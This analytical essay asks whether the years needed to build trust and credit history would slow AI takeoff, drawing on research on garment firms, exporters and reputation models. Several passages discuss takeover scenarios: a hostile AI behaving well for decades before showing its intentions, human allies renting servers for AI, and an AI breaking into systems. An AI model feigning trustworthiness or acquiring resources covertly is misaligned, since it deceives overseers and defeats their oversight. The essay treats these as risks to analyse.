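# Trust, reputation and credit history as a brake on how fast AI can act

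## The argument that building trust takes years and slows AI

Banks, suppliers and regulators check an applicant's record before they agree to anything large, and that record usually takes years to build. Some people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will quickly transform the world therefore argue that having to build its own record would slow down even an AI far cleverer than any human.

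The argument has no standard text. Economic sociologists have studied how firms come to rely on one another, economists have modelled when a good reputation is worth keeping, and writers on AI have made scattered remarks about both. The premises below are a reconstruction from these three sources.

The argument is that the need to build trust would slow AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) restates his bands as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades to centuries for a slow one. People who expect a fast takeoff predict a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build still better AI researchers. On that view, Forethought's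 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Others expect a similar acceleration with a visible build-up over years, while sceptics expect some bottleneck to hold progress back however the research goes. The trust argument is a sceptical one, but it applies to less than most bottleneck arguments do. Bostrom's bands measure only capability, which can grow inside a laboratory without outside help. Trust can delay only what depends on outsiders, namely influence over the world and any part of capability that needs their money or equipment.

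### The premises

1. To act on a large scale, an AI needs money, goods or permission that other people control.
2. Those people grant them on the strength of a track record.
3. A track record takes calendar time, because a dealing has to run its course before anyone can see how it ended.
4. Thinking faster does not shorten that time.
5. Trust is therefore a serial bottleneck: a step that must finish before the next can start, and that extra workers cannot shorten.

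Suppose an engineer arrives in a city where nobody knows her and asks a bank for $20 million to build a factory. She is brilliant, and her plans are the best the loan officer has seen. He can pay someone to check the plans, but he can't check whether she keeps projects on budget or would keep paying in a bad year when defaulting would cost her less. So he offers her $100,000 for one year, then $1 million for two years if she repays, then $5 million for three. She gets her $20 million after six years. If she were ten times as intelligent, she could draw up the plans in a day, but the first loan would still fall due in twelve months. Repaying it in the third month would not help much, because the bank would learn that she had cash then but not how she behaves when she has none.

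Each premise has exceptions. Premise 1 fails if the engineer already has $20 million, since she then needs no bank. It also fails for an AI that has a rich owner or breaks into the systems it wants. Premise 2 is weaker if the engineer can offer collateral, which is property she forfeits if she fails to pay. Premise 4 holds for a loan but much less well for deals that consist of thinking. If a customer orders software, a faster worker finishes sooner and can start the next order, so the worker also builds a track record faster. The argument is therefore not a general law, and its strength depends on how many of the important deals resemble the engineer's loan.

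### Trust, reputation, track record and credit history

Trust, track record, reputation and credit history are near-synonyms in everyday speech, but the argument goes wrong if they are confused. Trust is the willingness to let another party's conduct determine one's own gain or loss. A loan officer can trust someone who has no record at all, as when he lends to his brother. A track record is the observable history of completed dealings and their outcomes. Reputation is what third parties believe about someone from reports of past conduct. An engineer's reputation can be better than her record if a newspaper flatters her, or worse if her best work was for clients who never talk about it. A credit history is a track record of borrowing and repayment only, kept by lenders or credit bureaus (firms that collect such data), so even a spotless one is no evidence that the engineer's factories are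 structurally sound.

A track record cannot grow faster than dealings finish, so premise 3 is true of track records. But a reputation can spread across a city in an afternoon once there is something to report, and people may gain or lose trust in a single conversation. The argument therefore applies to trust only through premise 2, the claim that people with a lot to lose insist on a track record.

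Trust is also specific to a task. In an essay that began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, Ben Kuhn describes two managers whom he did not fully trust to set their teams' plans because they had joined about a week earlier. Two months later they were doing very well. Kuhn argues that low trust often just reflects missing data. When trust is low, he has to review the work more closely, and his colleagues have to spend time making it easy to inspect. This somewhat weakens premise 5, because a person without a record can often begin under close supervision while building one.

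*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't remember earlier sessions unless someone supplies the history in the text they read. This limits how much they could trust another party based on long familiarity. A credit bureau's file outlasts the session, though, and a model can read it in seconds. Someone outside the model still has to keep the file and make sure it describes the right party.

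### Three sources of delay

Building trust can take years for three reasons. The counterparty, the other side of the deal, wants to see a certain number of dealings first. The result of each deal is known only after a delay, called the outcome lag. Sometimes a rule also fixes a waiting period, as when a lender refuses every firm with less than three years of accounts, however good they are.

A record of *n* dealings, each with an outcome lag of *L*, takes about *n* × *L* to build if each dealing has to end before the next begins, and about *L* if they can all run at once. If there is also a waiting period, *W*, that starts on the first day, the applicant waits for *W* or for the record, whichever is longer. For example, four two-year loans take eight years one after another and two years all at once. Under a five-year rule, the borrower who took them all at once still waits five years.

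Running dealings in parallel removes the multiplication by *n* but does not shorten *L*. The outcome lag shrinks only if some early sign can stand in for the final result, and the waiting period shrinks only if whoever made the rule changes it. Parallel dealings may also provide less evidence than the same number in sequence. Four loans that all ran through the same two good years, for example, reveal little about how the borrower would handle a recession. Some dealings are also rare, and diligence does not make them arise sooner. Kuhn remarks that he has not yet seen most of his direct reports handle an underperforming team member, so he cannot assume that they would do it well.

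### Related arguments about AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to stating premise 2, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Responding to the thought experiment about an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips, they write that such a system "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. They also contrast AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games within hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which went through a similar loop of practice and improvement for more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. This resembles the engineer's ladder of loans, except that the driving made the cars better, while the loans change only what the bank knows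 about the engineer. Narayanan and Kapoor do not separate improving a system from learning how reliable it is, and much of the slowness they predict has other causes, such as working habits and knowledge that organisations never write down.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models an idea related to premise 4. It simulates an agent that makes progress by testing hypotheses. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis rather than one at random. Every test takes the same time, regardless of β. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are productive, the agent has a β + (1 − β)*r* chance of choosing a productive one. A more intelligent agent's advantage over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances. As *r* falls towards zero, this advantage approaches the ratio of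 their β values but never exceeds it. An agent with a β of 0.9 therefore has at most a ninefold advantage over one with a β of 0.1, however hard the problem is.

Luuk then adds compulsory authorisation delays to 10 of the 100 steps. In the fast, digital version of the simulation, this cuts the clever agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The delay adds proportionally more to the clever agent's total time because that agent was wasting almost none, while the duller agent was already wasting most of its time. For example, if one worker needs 10 days and another needs 90, a 20-day wait for both cuts the faster worker's lead from nine times to less than four.

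Luuk's simulation supports the idea that a fixed wait slows a fast thinker proportionally more. It is weaker evidence about trust, because the delays are built into the model and are the same for a newcomer as for an agent with a thousand successes. The simulation has an outcome lag and a waiting period but no growing track record. Luuk presents it as an illustration and does not claim that it models any deployed AI system.

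Sceptics might also cite Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Grace argues that individual intelligence explains little of a person's power. People today draw on what society has accumulated, and how much they can draw depends on their role, relationships and rights, such as whether anyone employs them, listens to them or pays them. The same would be true of an AI that gets its power by dealing with society, and people might choose to grant it little. She adds that the AI's earnings may go to its owners rather than to the AI itself. She later lists money, social standing, allies and "evident trustworthiness" among the things besides intelligence that help anyone gain power, and says that an AI may not have them in abundance.

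In her section headed "Trust", Grace also argues that people do not understand AI systems well enough to know their values or how they will behave in a given case. A slightly misaligned system, whose aims differ a little from its user's, is worth less because it does the job less well. Using a perfectly aligned system has a drawback too, because nobody can confirm that it is aligned. Grace concedes that AI might be useful enough for people to accept the risk. A commenter on the essay replied that competitors would follow whoever gained an edge from AI.

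Grace doesn't estimate how long an AI would take to earn trust, and time might not solve the problem she describes. A system that behaved well in a thousand small dealings could still have values that nobody has verified, while a reliable test of its values would resolve her objection as soon as the test was available. Her essay supports the argument that building trust takes years only if we also assume that people will accept a track record in place of verification, and that the record grows only as fast as dealings finish. Both assumptions are plausible, but Grace doesn't make them.

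The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, sees slow trust-building as a reason for alarm. A hostile AI that does not age could spend years or decades building trust and making itself indispensable before it showed its intentions. This does not refute premise 3 but makes it less reassuring. The engineer's bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because a swindler who wanted the $20 million would also repay the first $100,000.

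### Two replies

One reply is that an AI could borrow an existing reputation. The company that runs it may have decades of accounts, or a trusted party may promise to pay if the AI does not. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky on a version of this, in which human allies rent servers and buy property for AI systems. The paper objects to a related idea, a human "front man", because the AI would then depend on that person.

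The other reply is that an AI could build its own record faster than a person can. It could run many copies at once, choose dealings that end quickly, and report on its work often enough that a counterparty learns more from each dealing. Luuk, whose argument depends on tests that cannot be sped up, accepts that trial and error can run quickly and in parallel in purely digital settings.

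## How firms come to trust each other: New York dressmakers and a poultry exporter

Social scientists have studied for decades how companies that start as strangers come to rely on each other. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay reported that Wisconsin businessmen often planned their agreements only in part. They usually settled disputes between themselves rather than through the law, partly because they wanted to keep doing business. In 1985 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued more generally that economic action is "embedded" in social relations. Whom people know affects whom they deal with and how, which can help or hinder trade.

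The sociologist Brian Uzzi considered Granovetter's claim useful but too vague to test. So he studied how it worked among the New York firms that made "better dresses", which sold in shops for $80 to $250 (*The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, 1996).

### Close ties in the dress trade

A dress manufacturer usually designs and markets dresses and pays contractors to cut and sew them. Opening a contractor's shop was cheap, and many shops could do the same work, so a manufacturer could easily replace one it disliked. This is the kind of market where social ties should matter least. Manufacturers tended to be Italian or Jewish and contractors Chinese, so most partners did not share an ethnic community either. Uzzi spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms, whose annual sales ranged from $500,000 to $1 billion.

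The interviewees described two kinds of business relationship. In an arm's-length tie, the firms discussed little besides price, and either would leave for a better offer. In a close tie, they did things for each other that no contract required. If fabric turned out faulty, a close partner might make a short jacket from it instead of a long one, while a stranger would send it back and refuse to pay. A factory that knew a manufacturer's style would notice that a rushed pattern was coming out wrong, while a new factory would just sew it. One manufacturer told only his close partners which of next season's designs were selling well. Other manufacturers found work for a contractor that might otherwise have closed, even when another shop offered them a discount.

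One chief executive explained why he needed trust. He might send out fabric for 500 garments and get 480 back. The contractor could have stolen the other 20, but so could the trucker, and the contractor could claim that the original shipment was short. A track record is less informative when nobody can tell what really happened in each dealing. The manufacturer can only wait to see whether one contractor's shipments come up short more often than the others', and that takes many shipments.

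Another manufacturer, who was moving all his production to Asia, visited his close contractors nine months ahead to warn them, but told the rest nothing. Economists' models of repeated dealing predict that cooperation collapses once both sides know the relationship will soon end, so the contractors he warned would be expected to let their quality slip. One of them told Uzzi that he had kept his quality up, and not to protect his reputation. If he was right about his motives, a close tie offers some protection against the swindler who behaves well only until the biggest deal. But this is a single case, and the contractor was describing his own good conduct.

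### How an introduction starts a tie

Close ties mostly began between people who already knew each other or had a friend in common. Norman, a businessman, asked the head of a cutting firm to help Diana, a manufacturer in difficulty. The cutter knew almost nothing about her finances and had never worked for her, but because Norman had asked, he cut her garments for 40 cents each when the work was worth 80. Diana signed no contract, put up no collateral and did not guarantee him later work. Her company recovered, and the two firms formed a close tie of their own.

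Uzzi thinks that a go-between like Norman leads each firm to expect the same behaviour from the other as it expects from him, and calls in a favour that one of them owes him. The firms then go through a trial period. If each returns the other's favours and adds some of its own, their relationship no longer depends on the go-between.

This weakens premise 2, the claim that people grant money, goods or permission on the strength of a track record. The cutter relied on Norman's record rather than Diana's. Norman may have needed years to earn that standing, yet he passed some of it to Diana with one request. It is less clear how much such introductions can achieve. The cutter was giving up only 40 cents a garment, which doesn't show that an introduction would secure a $20 million loan, and Norman could hardly have asked for the same favour every week. Introductions also help only those newcomers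 who know somebody like Norman.

Firms without an introduction had a harder time finding firms to work with. One chief executive would give an unknown firm a chance after calling its bank and checking data from Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit information about businesses, but he said most contractors did not work this way. Another tried contractors "off the street" only when he was very busy. A third guessed that perhaps one in ten such contractors would be any good.

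Reputation also helped less than Uzzi had expected. One interviewee said that manufacturers could play "hit-and-run for years" before their reputations caught up with them. The market was large, firms opened and closed all the time, and the gossip was contradictory. The people who knew most also had reasons to keep quiet. Another interviewee never told anyone about his best customers, because he did not want competitors to approach them.

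### Do close ties help firms survive?

Uzzi used the garment workers' union's records on 479 contractors to find out whether close ties helped firms survive. About a quarter of the contractors in the trade closed during 1991. The records contained no measure of friendship, but his interviewees had told him that firms concentrate their business on partners they have close ties with. He therefore measured how concentrated each contractor's work was, by squaring the share of output that went to each manufacturer and adding up the squares. A contractor that sends 40, 50 and 10 percent of its work to three manufacturers scores 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.42, and one that works for a single manufacturer scores 1.

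With other characteristics held at their averages, contractors with the most scattered work had a predicted 27 percent chance of failing that year, compared with 14 percent for those with the most concentrated work. Contractors that belonged to a group of firms linked by family, friendship or shared ownership also failed less often.

Close ties on the manufacturers' side could also harm contractors. Uzzi calculated a similar score for each manufacturer, based on how it divided its work among contractors, then averaged the scores of all the manufacturers a contractor worked for. Contractors were more likely to fail when this average was very low or very high. Based on his coefficients, failure was least likely at an average of about 0.26, roughly the score of a manufacturer that split its work equally among four contractors.

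His explanation is that manufacturers who deal only with a few favourites hear too little from the rest of the market. He cites other researchers who blamed closed networks for part of the decline of steelmaking in the Ruhr and watchmaking in Switzerland. Feelings can also override business sense, leading a firm to spend more than it can afford on helping friends or on revenge. One chief executive said of a close partner who had been cheated that "he'll stay in business just long enough to get even". The evidence that a middle value is safest is weaker than the evidence that concentrated work helps. It is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

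None of these figures proves that trust kept the contractors in business. Good contractors may survive because of the quality of their work, which may also attract large, steady customers. Uzzi allowed for each contractor's age, size and number of customers, and his interviewees believed that close ties helped, but he accepts that cause and effect can't be determined from the numbers alone. Nor do the figures measure how long trust takes to build. His score measures how a contractor divided its work over less than two years, and a contractor could have given all of it to a manufacturer it had met the month before.

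More than 80 percent of manufacturers' ties to contractors were what Uzzi counts as arm's length, meaning they carried a tenth or less of the manufacturer's business. But firms often combined a few large relationships with many small ones, and about half of the manufacturers gave a quarter or more of their work to their main contractor. A contractor could therefore get orders from a manufacturer that did not trust it much, but these orders were usually small and came without the favours that close partners did for each other.

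A relationship can also change the price of a deal. In *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital* (1999), the same sociologist used national data on small-business lending and found that firms with social ties to their lender paid lower interest rates.

### Paying for chicken before or after it ships

*Poultry in Motion* (Antràs and Foley, 2015) has more detailed evidence on how payment terms change as two firms get to know each other. It uses the records of an American company that exports frozen and refrigerated food, mostly poultry. The records cover about $7 billion of sales to more than 140 countries between 1996 and 2009, and give the payment terms of every sale.

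Most of the food travels by sea. The importer may refuse to pay if the exporter ships first, and the exporter may send bad chicken if the importer pays first. The company used four main kinds of terms to deal with these risks.

| Terms | When the exporter gets its money | Share of all sales | Share of sales to new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in advance | Before it ships the goods | 42.4% | 51.3% |
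| Letter of credit | Once it has shipped as agreed, from a bank that promised beforehand to pay | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Documentary collection | Usually when the goods arrive and the importer's bank pays to obtain title to them | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Open account | Usually 7 to 30 days after the goods arrive | 41.3% | 22.6% |

New customers paid in advance more often than others and received much less credit, but more than a fifth of the exporter's sales to them were on open account from the start.

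Customers paid in advance less often as they bought more. They did so in 59.4 percent of transactions during their first $25,000 of purchases, and in 10.7 percent once their total had passed $5 million.

The bank in the engineer's case tested her with a small loan. The exporter could have tested new customers by sending a small shipment before they paid, but Antràs and Foley explain why it was reluctant to. Profit margins in the business are only 3 to 4 percent, so the exporter would need roughly 24 to 32 successful sales to make up for one unpaid shipment of the same size. Many customers also left within a year, before the exporter could benefit from a successful test. And the exporter said that once an importer had paid after shipment, it was very hard to make that importer pay in advance again.

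### How many shipments does it take?

Antràs and Foley modeled how an exporter chooses between demanding cash in advance and selling on credit. One side has to finance the goods while they travel. Suppose this costs the importer 3 percent of the price if it pays in advance, but costs the exporter only 1 percent if it waits for its money, because American firms can borrow more cheaply. Credit is then cheaper as long as the importer pays. The exporter should demand cash in advance if it expects to collect less than 1.01 ÷ 1.03, or about 98 cents, of each dollar it bills.

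What it expects to collect depends on the courts and on the customer's record. In the model, some importers always pay. The others sometimes run short of money, and then pay in full only if a court makes them. Let *p* be the share of new importers who always pay, and *s* the chance that one of the others pays for any given shipment. After *n* shipments without a default, the probability that the customer is one who always pays is

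*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*ⁿ).

For example, suppose that half of new importers always pay and the others run short of money on one shipment in five. Suppose also that courts enforce half of all contracts and that the exporter recovers nothing after a default. An unreliable importer then defaults on one shipment in ten. The exporter expects to collect 95 cents per dollar from a new importer, so it asks for cash in advance. After 14 shipments without a default, the probability that the customer always pays has risen from 50 to 81 percent. This raises the amount the exporter expects to collect just above the break-even point, so it offers credit.

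A customer who orders every week could reach the 14 shipments in about three months, while one who orders every two months would need more than two years. Orders that all fell in one good season would be weaker evidence, though.

Prepayment also has a drawback as a way to build a record, because a customer who always pays in advance can't default on the exporter. Fourteen prepaid shipments are therefore weak evidence of how that customer would treat a debt. Antràs and Foley avoid this problem by assuming that the importer borrows the prepayment from a local bank and that everyone hears if the importer fails to repay. Without such news, the exporter learns that the customer wants chicken and can find the cash, but learns much less about whether the customer keeps promises.

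### When courts do the work of a relationship

If courts in the same example enforced nine contracts in ten, the exporter would expect to collect 99 cents per dollar from a newcomer and would give credit on the first shipment. Legal systems in the common-law tradition, which began in England, tend to protect private contracts more strongly than those in the civil-law tradition, which is usual in continental Europe and Latin America. In the exporter's actual sales, importers paid in advance for 63.8 percent of sales to civil-law countries, but only 4.0 percent of sales to common-law countries.

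These countries also differ in other ways, such as wealth and distance from the United States. After allowing for wealth, distance, product and year, Antràs and Foley estimated the probability of cash in advance at 31.7 percent in civil-law countries and 4.0 percent in common-law countries, a little under half of the original gap. Legal tradition is only a rough guide to how well courts work, but most of Antràs and Foley's other measures, such as managers' confidence in the legal system, gave similar results. Courts mattered more when customers were farther away. Distant customers were 61.0 percentage points more likely to pay after shipment if they were in common-law countries rather than civil-law ones, while the difference among nearby customers was 13.4 points.

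In common-law countries, a customer's past purchases made almost no difference to its terms. The model predicts this because an exporter that can rely on a court has less need to know the customer. Good courts can help a newcomer from its first day, before it has had the many dealings it takes to build a relationship.

Where courts are weak, prepayment protects the exporter, but the importer often has to borrow to pay in advance. Its bank then takes on the risk of trusting the importer and has to rely on the same weak courts. In Antràs and Foley's model, weak courts therefore lead to more prepayment only if the local bank is better than a distant exporter at getting money out of the importer. They think this is likely, since the bank is nearby and probably knows the business.

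One exporter's habits might not be typical, but a survey of export-credit specialists in several industries also found that firms sold on open account more often where contracts were easier to enforce. The survey could not show how terms change as a relationship grows, so the evidence on that comes from this company alone.

### Dealings, years or survivors?

Factors other than growing trust could have produced much of the fall from 59.4 to 10.7 percent. Customers who have to pay in advance may buy less and never reach $5 million. Customers in different countries face different courts, and country alone accounts for about 77 percent of the variation in whether a customer paid after shipment. Unreliable customers also disappear from the data. In many years, more than a third of the customers from one year bought nothing in the next, so the customers that passed $5 million are the ones that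 lasted.

Antràs and Foley dealt with this by comparing each customer's later terms with its own earlier ones. In civil-law countries, a customer became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to pay in advance each time its past purchases doubled. Going from $25,000 to $5 million takes between seven and eight doublings, which would lower the probability by about 12 points, compared with the original fall of 49 points. So even in civil-law countries, only about a quarter of a fall that large would come from the exporter changing how it treated the same customer. The rest would come from differences between customers who bought a little and customers who bought a lot.

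The calculation measures the effect of past dealings and gives very little information about the effect of time. Antràs and Foley got similar results when they used the number of past transactions instead of their value. They also adjusted for the calendar year of each sale. If every customer's terms had improved by the same amount each year, their method would have treated this as a change in the exporter's general policy and left it out of the 12 points. Waiting may therefore have had a separate effect that they did not measure.

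This is mixed evidence for premise 3, that a track record takes calendar time. The outcome of each sale takes weeks or months to emerge, because the chicken has to cross an ocean before the bill falls due. But there is no sign in the results that a customer had to spend a fixed number of years with the exporter before getting credit.

### What it costs to be a stranger

A new partner can often trade immediately if it accepts worse terms. At the borrowing costs in the example above, paying in advance for $100,000 of chicken costs the importer $3,000 in financing, while giving credit would cost the exporter $1,000. The lack of trust therefore adds about $2,000 to the cost of the sale. This is a lot in a business with margins of 3 to 4 percent, but it doesn't delay the shipment.

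New customers are at a greater disadvantage in a crisis. In normal times, a new customer was about 10 percentage points more likely to pay in advance than an established customer in the same country. During the financial crisis, between October 2008 and June 2009, the difference grew by 8 points. Antràs and Foley also found that existing customers who had never been allowed to pay after shipment cut their purchases by 17.3 percentage points more than customers who had always been allowed to. Some of the customers who had to prepay may have been weaker businesses, but a firm that has to find cash before every order is also more exposed when banks stop lending.

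The exporter's records contain only completed sales, so they leave out importers that could not raise the cash to pay in advance or did not trust the exporter enough to do so. We therefore cannot tell from them how often requiring unfamiliar importers to pay first prevented a sale. The exporter was also unusually safe to pay in advance, because food regulations limited its ability to ship bad goods. That may be why it seldom needed letters of credit, which protect both buyer and seller but carry high bank fees.

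Paying in advance can replace trust only if the buyer has the money or can borrow it. An AI company with enough cash could buy computers from a supplier that had never heard of it. The engineer cannot pay her bank in advance, because she is asking it to lend her money. A higher interest rate might make the bank more willing to lend, but she would still have to persuade it that she was likely to repay.

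## A borrower with no credit history

A lender is repaid only after it lends, so it has to decide how much to trust a borrower it doesn't know. Suppose half of new borrowers are sound, with a 1 percent chance of defaulting in any month, and the other half are risky, with a 5 percent chance. The lender can't tell them apart from their applications, so it has to watch what they do. A month without a default is weak evidence that a borrower is sound, because a risky borrower also has a 95 percent chance of getting through the month.

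### How many clean months does a lender need?

The odds that a new borrower is sound start at 1 to 1, and each clean month multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. After *n* clean months they are

(0.99 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ to 1.

A lender that wants to be 95 percent sure (odds of 19 to 1) needs to see 72 clean months. After the first year it is only 62 percent sure.

If risky borrowers defaulted at 20 percent a month instead, 14 months would be enough, because so few of them would last that long. The wait therefore depends on how revealing each month is. It also depends on who applies:

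| Share of new borrowers who are sound | Clean months needed if risky borrowers default at 5% a month | Clean months needed if they default at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 25 |
| 50% | 72 | 14 |
| 90% | 19 | 4 |

Several independent loans running at once would supply these months sooner.

Requiring 72 clean months would also shut out many good borrowers. Even with a 1 percent monthly risk of default, slightly more than half of good borrowers default at least once in six years. One default divides the odds that a borrower is good by five, and it takes about 39 clean months to make up for that.

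American banks went through something similar before the Civil War, when private banks issued their own paper money. According to *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets*, people accepted a new bank's notes only at an extra discount, which shrank as the bank survived. The discount also gave holders a reason to take the notes back to the bank and demand payment, so new banks faced frequent tests. The telegraph and the railroad made it easier to learn which banks were sound. When news travels faster, people can learn more about a borrower in the same amount of time.

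### When borrowers choose how much risk to take

The calculation so far treats a borrower's chance of default as fixed. In Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989), some borrowers can choose how much risk to take, and a good record can change that choice.

Diamond's model has three types of borrower. Safe borrowers have only a safe project, which always earns enough to repay the loan. Risky borrowers have only a risky project, which pays more than the safe one if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average, the risky project earns less than the lender could get elsewhere. The third type, which this report calls choosers, can pick either project each time they borrow. Every loan is the same size. Lenders can't see which project a borrower picks or how much it earns, only whether the borrower repaid earlier loans.

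For example, suppose that every loan is $100 and lenders could earn $10 on that sum without risk. The safe project returns $118. The risky one returns $137 with a probability of 80 percent, which is worth $109.60 on average. Suppose also that 30 percent of borrowers are risky, only a few are choosers, and the rest are safe.

The lender cannot tell the types apart, so it charges everyone the same. It expects 94 percent of new borrowers to repay, and has to ask each of them for $117.02 to get $110 on average. Anyone who defaults can't be a safe borrower, so lenders refuse to deal with that person again. The borrowers who remain include fewer risky ones after every round, which makes the next loan cheaper. If *f* is the original share of risky borrowers, *q* the chance that a risky project succeeds, and *r* the amount lenders need on average, the repayment due on loan number *t* is

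*r* × (1 − *f* + *f q*ᵗ⁻¹) ÷ (1 − *f* + *f q*ᵗ).

The top of the fraction is the share of the original borrowers who have never defaulted, and the bottom is the share who will also repay this time. By the eleventh loan, the amount due has fallen to $110.98.

A chooser on its first loan would make 98 cents from the safe project. The risky project would earn it $15.98 on average, because the lender bears most of the loss if the project fails. The risky project is worth $15.00 more today, but taking it gives the chooser a 20 percent chance of losing access to credit forever. If the chooser values a dollar one loan later at 90 cents and expects to go on borrowing indefinitely, that access is worth about $59. A 20 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $11.80, which is less than the $15.00 gain, so the chooser takes the risk.

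By the eleventh loan, cheaper credit has raised the value of a clean record to about $69. The risky project is worth $13.80 more than the safe one, but its 20 percent chance of losing the clean record now costs $13.89 on average. The chooser therefore switches to the safe project and sticks with it. Reputation deters borrowers from taking risks only once a clean record is valuable enough, which takes ten loans in this example. Only about 11 percent of choosers get that far, because all ten risky projects have to succeed.

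The delay comes from the risky borrowers among the newcomers. If there were none in the example, the first loan would already cost $110, a clean record would be worth $72, and a chooser would behave well from the beginning. If more than about 34 percent were risky, lenders would have to ask for more than the $118 that a safe project earns, and nobody could borrow. So an honest newcomer can face anything from no wait to a closed market, depending on how many of the others are risky.

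This complicates premise 3, the claim that a track record takes calendar time. In Diamond's model, time reveals what borrowers were like all along, but it also gives those who can choose how to behave a reason to behave better, much as collateral would. A borrower with something valuable to lose from the start might not need the ten loans.

The process is slow partly because the model assumes that lenders learn only one fact per loan and that nobody inspects the project. A bank that watches its borrower closely, or knows it well, learns more. Diamond expects new firms to use such banks while they build a record, and firms with a long good record to borrow directly from investors. A later paper, *Monitoring and Reputation* (Diamond, 1991), concludes that borrowers with middling credit ratings are the ones that rely on monitored bank loans. The assumption that one default ends all credit matters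 less, since a sharp rise in the interest rate has a similar effect.

As in other models of repeated dealing, discipline also breaks down near the end, when choosers go back to risky projects for their last few loans.

### Why small loans say little about large ones

In Diamond's model, all loans are the same size, but a newcomer usually starts with small ones. Suppose a good reputation is worth $2 million to the engineer from the first section. Even if she were a swindler, she would be foolish to default on a $100,000 loan, because she would lose 20 times what she gained. If honest and dishonest borrowers are equally likely to repay a loan, even a hundred such repayments give the bank no more reason to think she is honest.

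Repaying a loan is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest borrower would be tempted to keep the money. Raising the amounts step by step doesn't fully solve this problem, because a swindler who owes $5 million now has a reason to repay it and keep a good name so that he can borrow $20 million next year.

Small loans also test different abilities than large ones do. Someone who can run a workshop on $100,000 may be unable to manage the suppliers, staff and delays of a $20 million factory. But small loans still help a bank identify people who are careless, chronically short of cash or too impatient to wait for a larger gain, and those may be most of the borrowers it worries about.

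The bank can keep each loan smaller than what the borrower would lose by defaulting. It then doesn't need to know whether she is honest. The limit rises only as fast as her future business becomes more valuable to her, unless she can also offer collateral.

### When sellers can erase their failures

In the cases so far, every default stayed on the record. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studied what happens when records can be erased. His examples include online sellers who get bad reviews deleted by paying customers or threatening to sue them.

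In his model, a firm deals with one customer after another. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases a result. An opportunistic firm chooses high or low quality each time and can then erase the result, which costs less than supplying high quality would have. Customers see the results that remain, but not how many are missing or how old the firm is. After each sale, the firm has a small chance of closing for unrelated reasons, and this chance determines its expected lifespan.

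An opportunistic firm can then cheat and still keep a spotless record, but cheating can't make the record longer, because each good sale adds one entry and an erased sale adds none. The length of a record is therefore the only part of it that indicates honesty.

This is hard on honest firms that have just opened. Suppose that 90 percent of firms are honest and the average firm lasts for 1,000 sales. At any moment, only about one honest firm in 1,000 has yet to make its first sale. If every opportunistic firm cheated and erased each time, all of them would have empty records. The chance that a firm with an empty record is honest would be

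(0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1),

or 0.9 percent, although nine firms in ten are honest. If the average firm lasted for only 100 sales, the chance would be about 8 percent. The longer honest firms last, the more of them have long records, and the more suspicious a short record looks.

Opportunistic firms would not cheat every time. If they did, a single good entry would prove that a firm was honest, and earning one would be well worth the cost. In equilibrium, where no firm or customer could do better by acting differently, some opportunistic firms supply high quality for a while to lengthen their records. Customers' trust therefore grows only gradually as a firm's record gets longer.

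Pei shows that if opportunistic firms hide all their failures, the number of good sales needed for a full reputation is at least about

*p* × *L*,

where *L* is the expected lifespan in sales and *p* is the chance that an opportunistic firm with an empty record supplies high quality. With a lifespan of 1,000 sales and a *p* of one half, customers would not be certain of a firm's honesty until it had about 500 good entries. If firms lasted ten times as long and *p* stayed the same, it would take about 5,000.

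But opportunistic firms won't invest in high quality unless each good entry brings a noticeable gain in trust. Trust can't rise above certainty, so the number of such gains in a row is limited. If firms last long enough, the minimum number of good sales exceeds this limit. In Pei's main theorem, some opportunistic firms therefore supply low quality at the very beginning and leave the evidence on their record, which makes the firms that still have clean records more believable. An opportunistic firm would expose itself like this only if keeping a clean record were worth almost nothing, so reputation brings such firms almost no profit over their lifetimes. The same applies to an honest firm with the same costs and revenues, because an opportunistic firm could have copied everything it did.

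The theorem holds for any share of opportunistic firms, however small, if firms live long enough. Letting honest firms show only part of their history, such as their last ten sales, can raise profits, but only if honest firms are common enough that customers would trust a firm they knew nothing about. Even then, Pei proves that when firms are long-lived, no such rule gives opportunistic firms a higher payoff than they could get without any disclosure.

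### What Pei's result would mean for a fast seller

An AI company could complete its 500 good sales in an afternoon if it were the only fast seller and customers did not know this. But if every seller became ten times faster and stayed in business for as many years as before, the average lifespan would contain ten times as many sales. The minimum record would also be ten times as long, so the wait in years would stay the same. This supports premise 4, the claim that thinking faster does not shorten the wait, better than the engineer's loan does, because it applies even to dealings that finish instantly.

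It depends on strong assumptions, however, and the most fragile is that customers don't know a firm's age. If they could look up when a firm opened, a record of only one month of good sales would be what they'd expect from an honest month-old firm but would look suspicious for a ten-year-old one.

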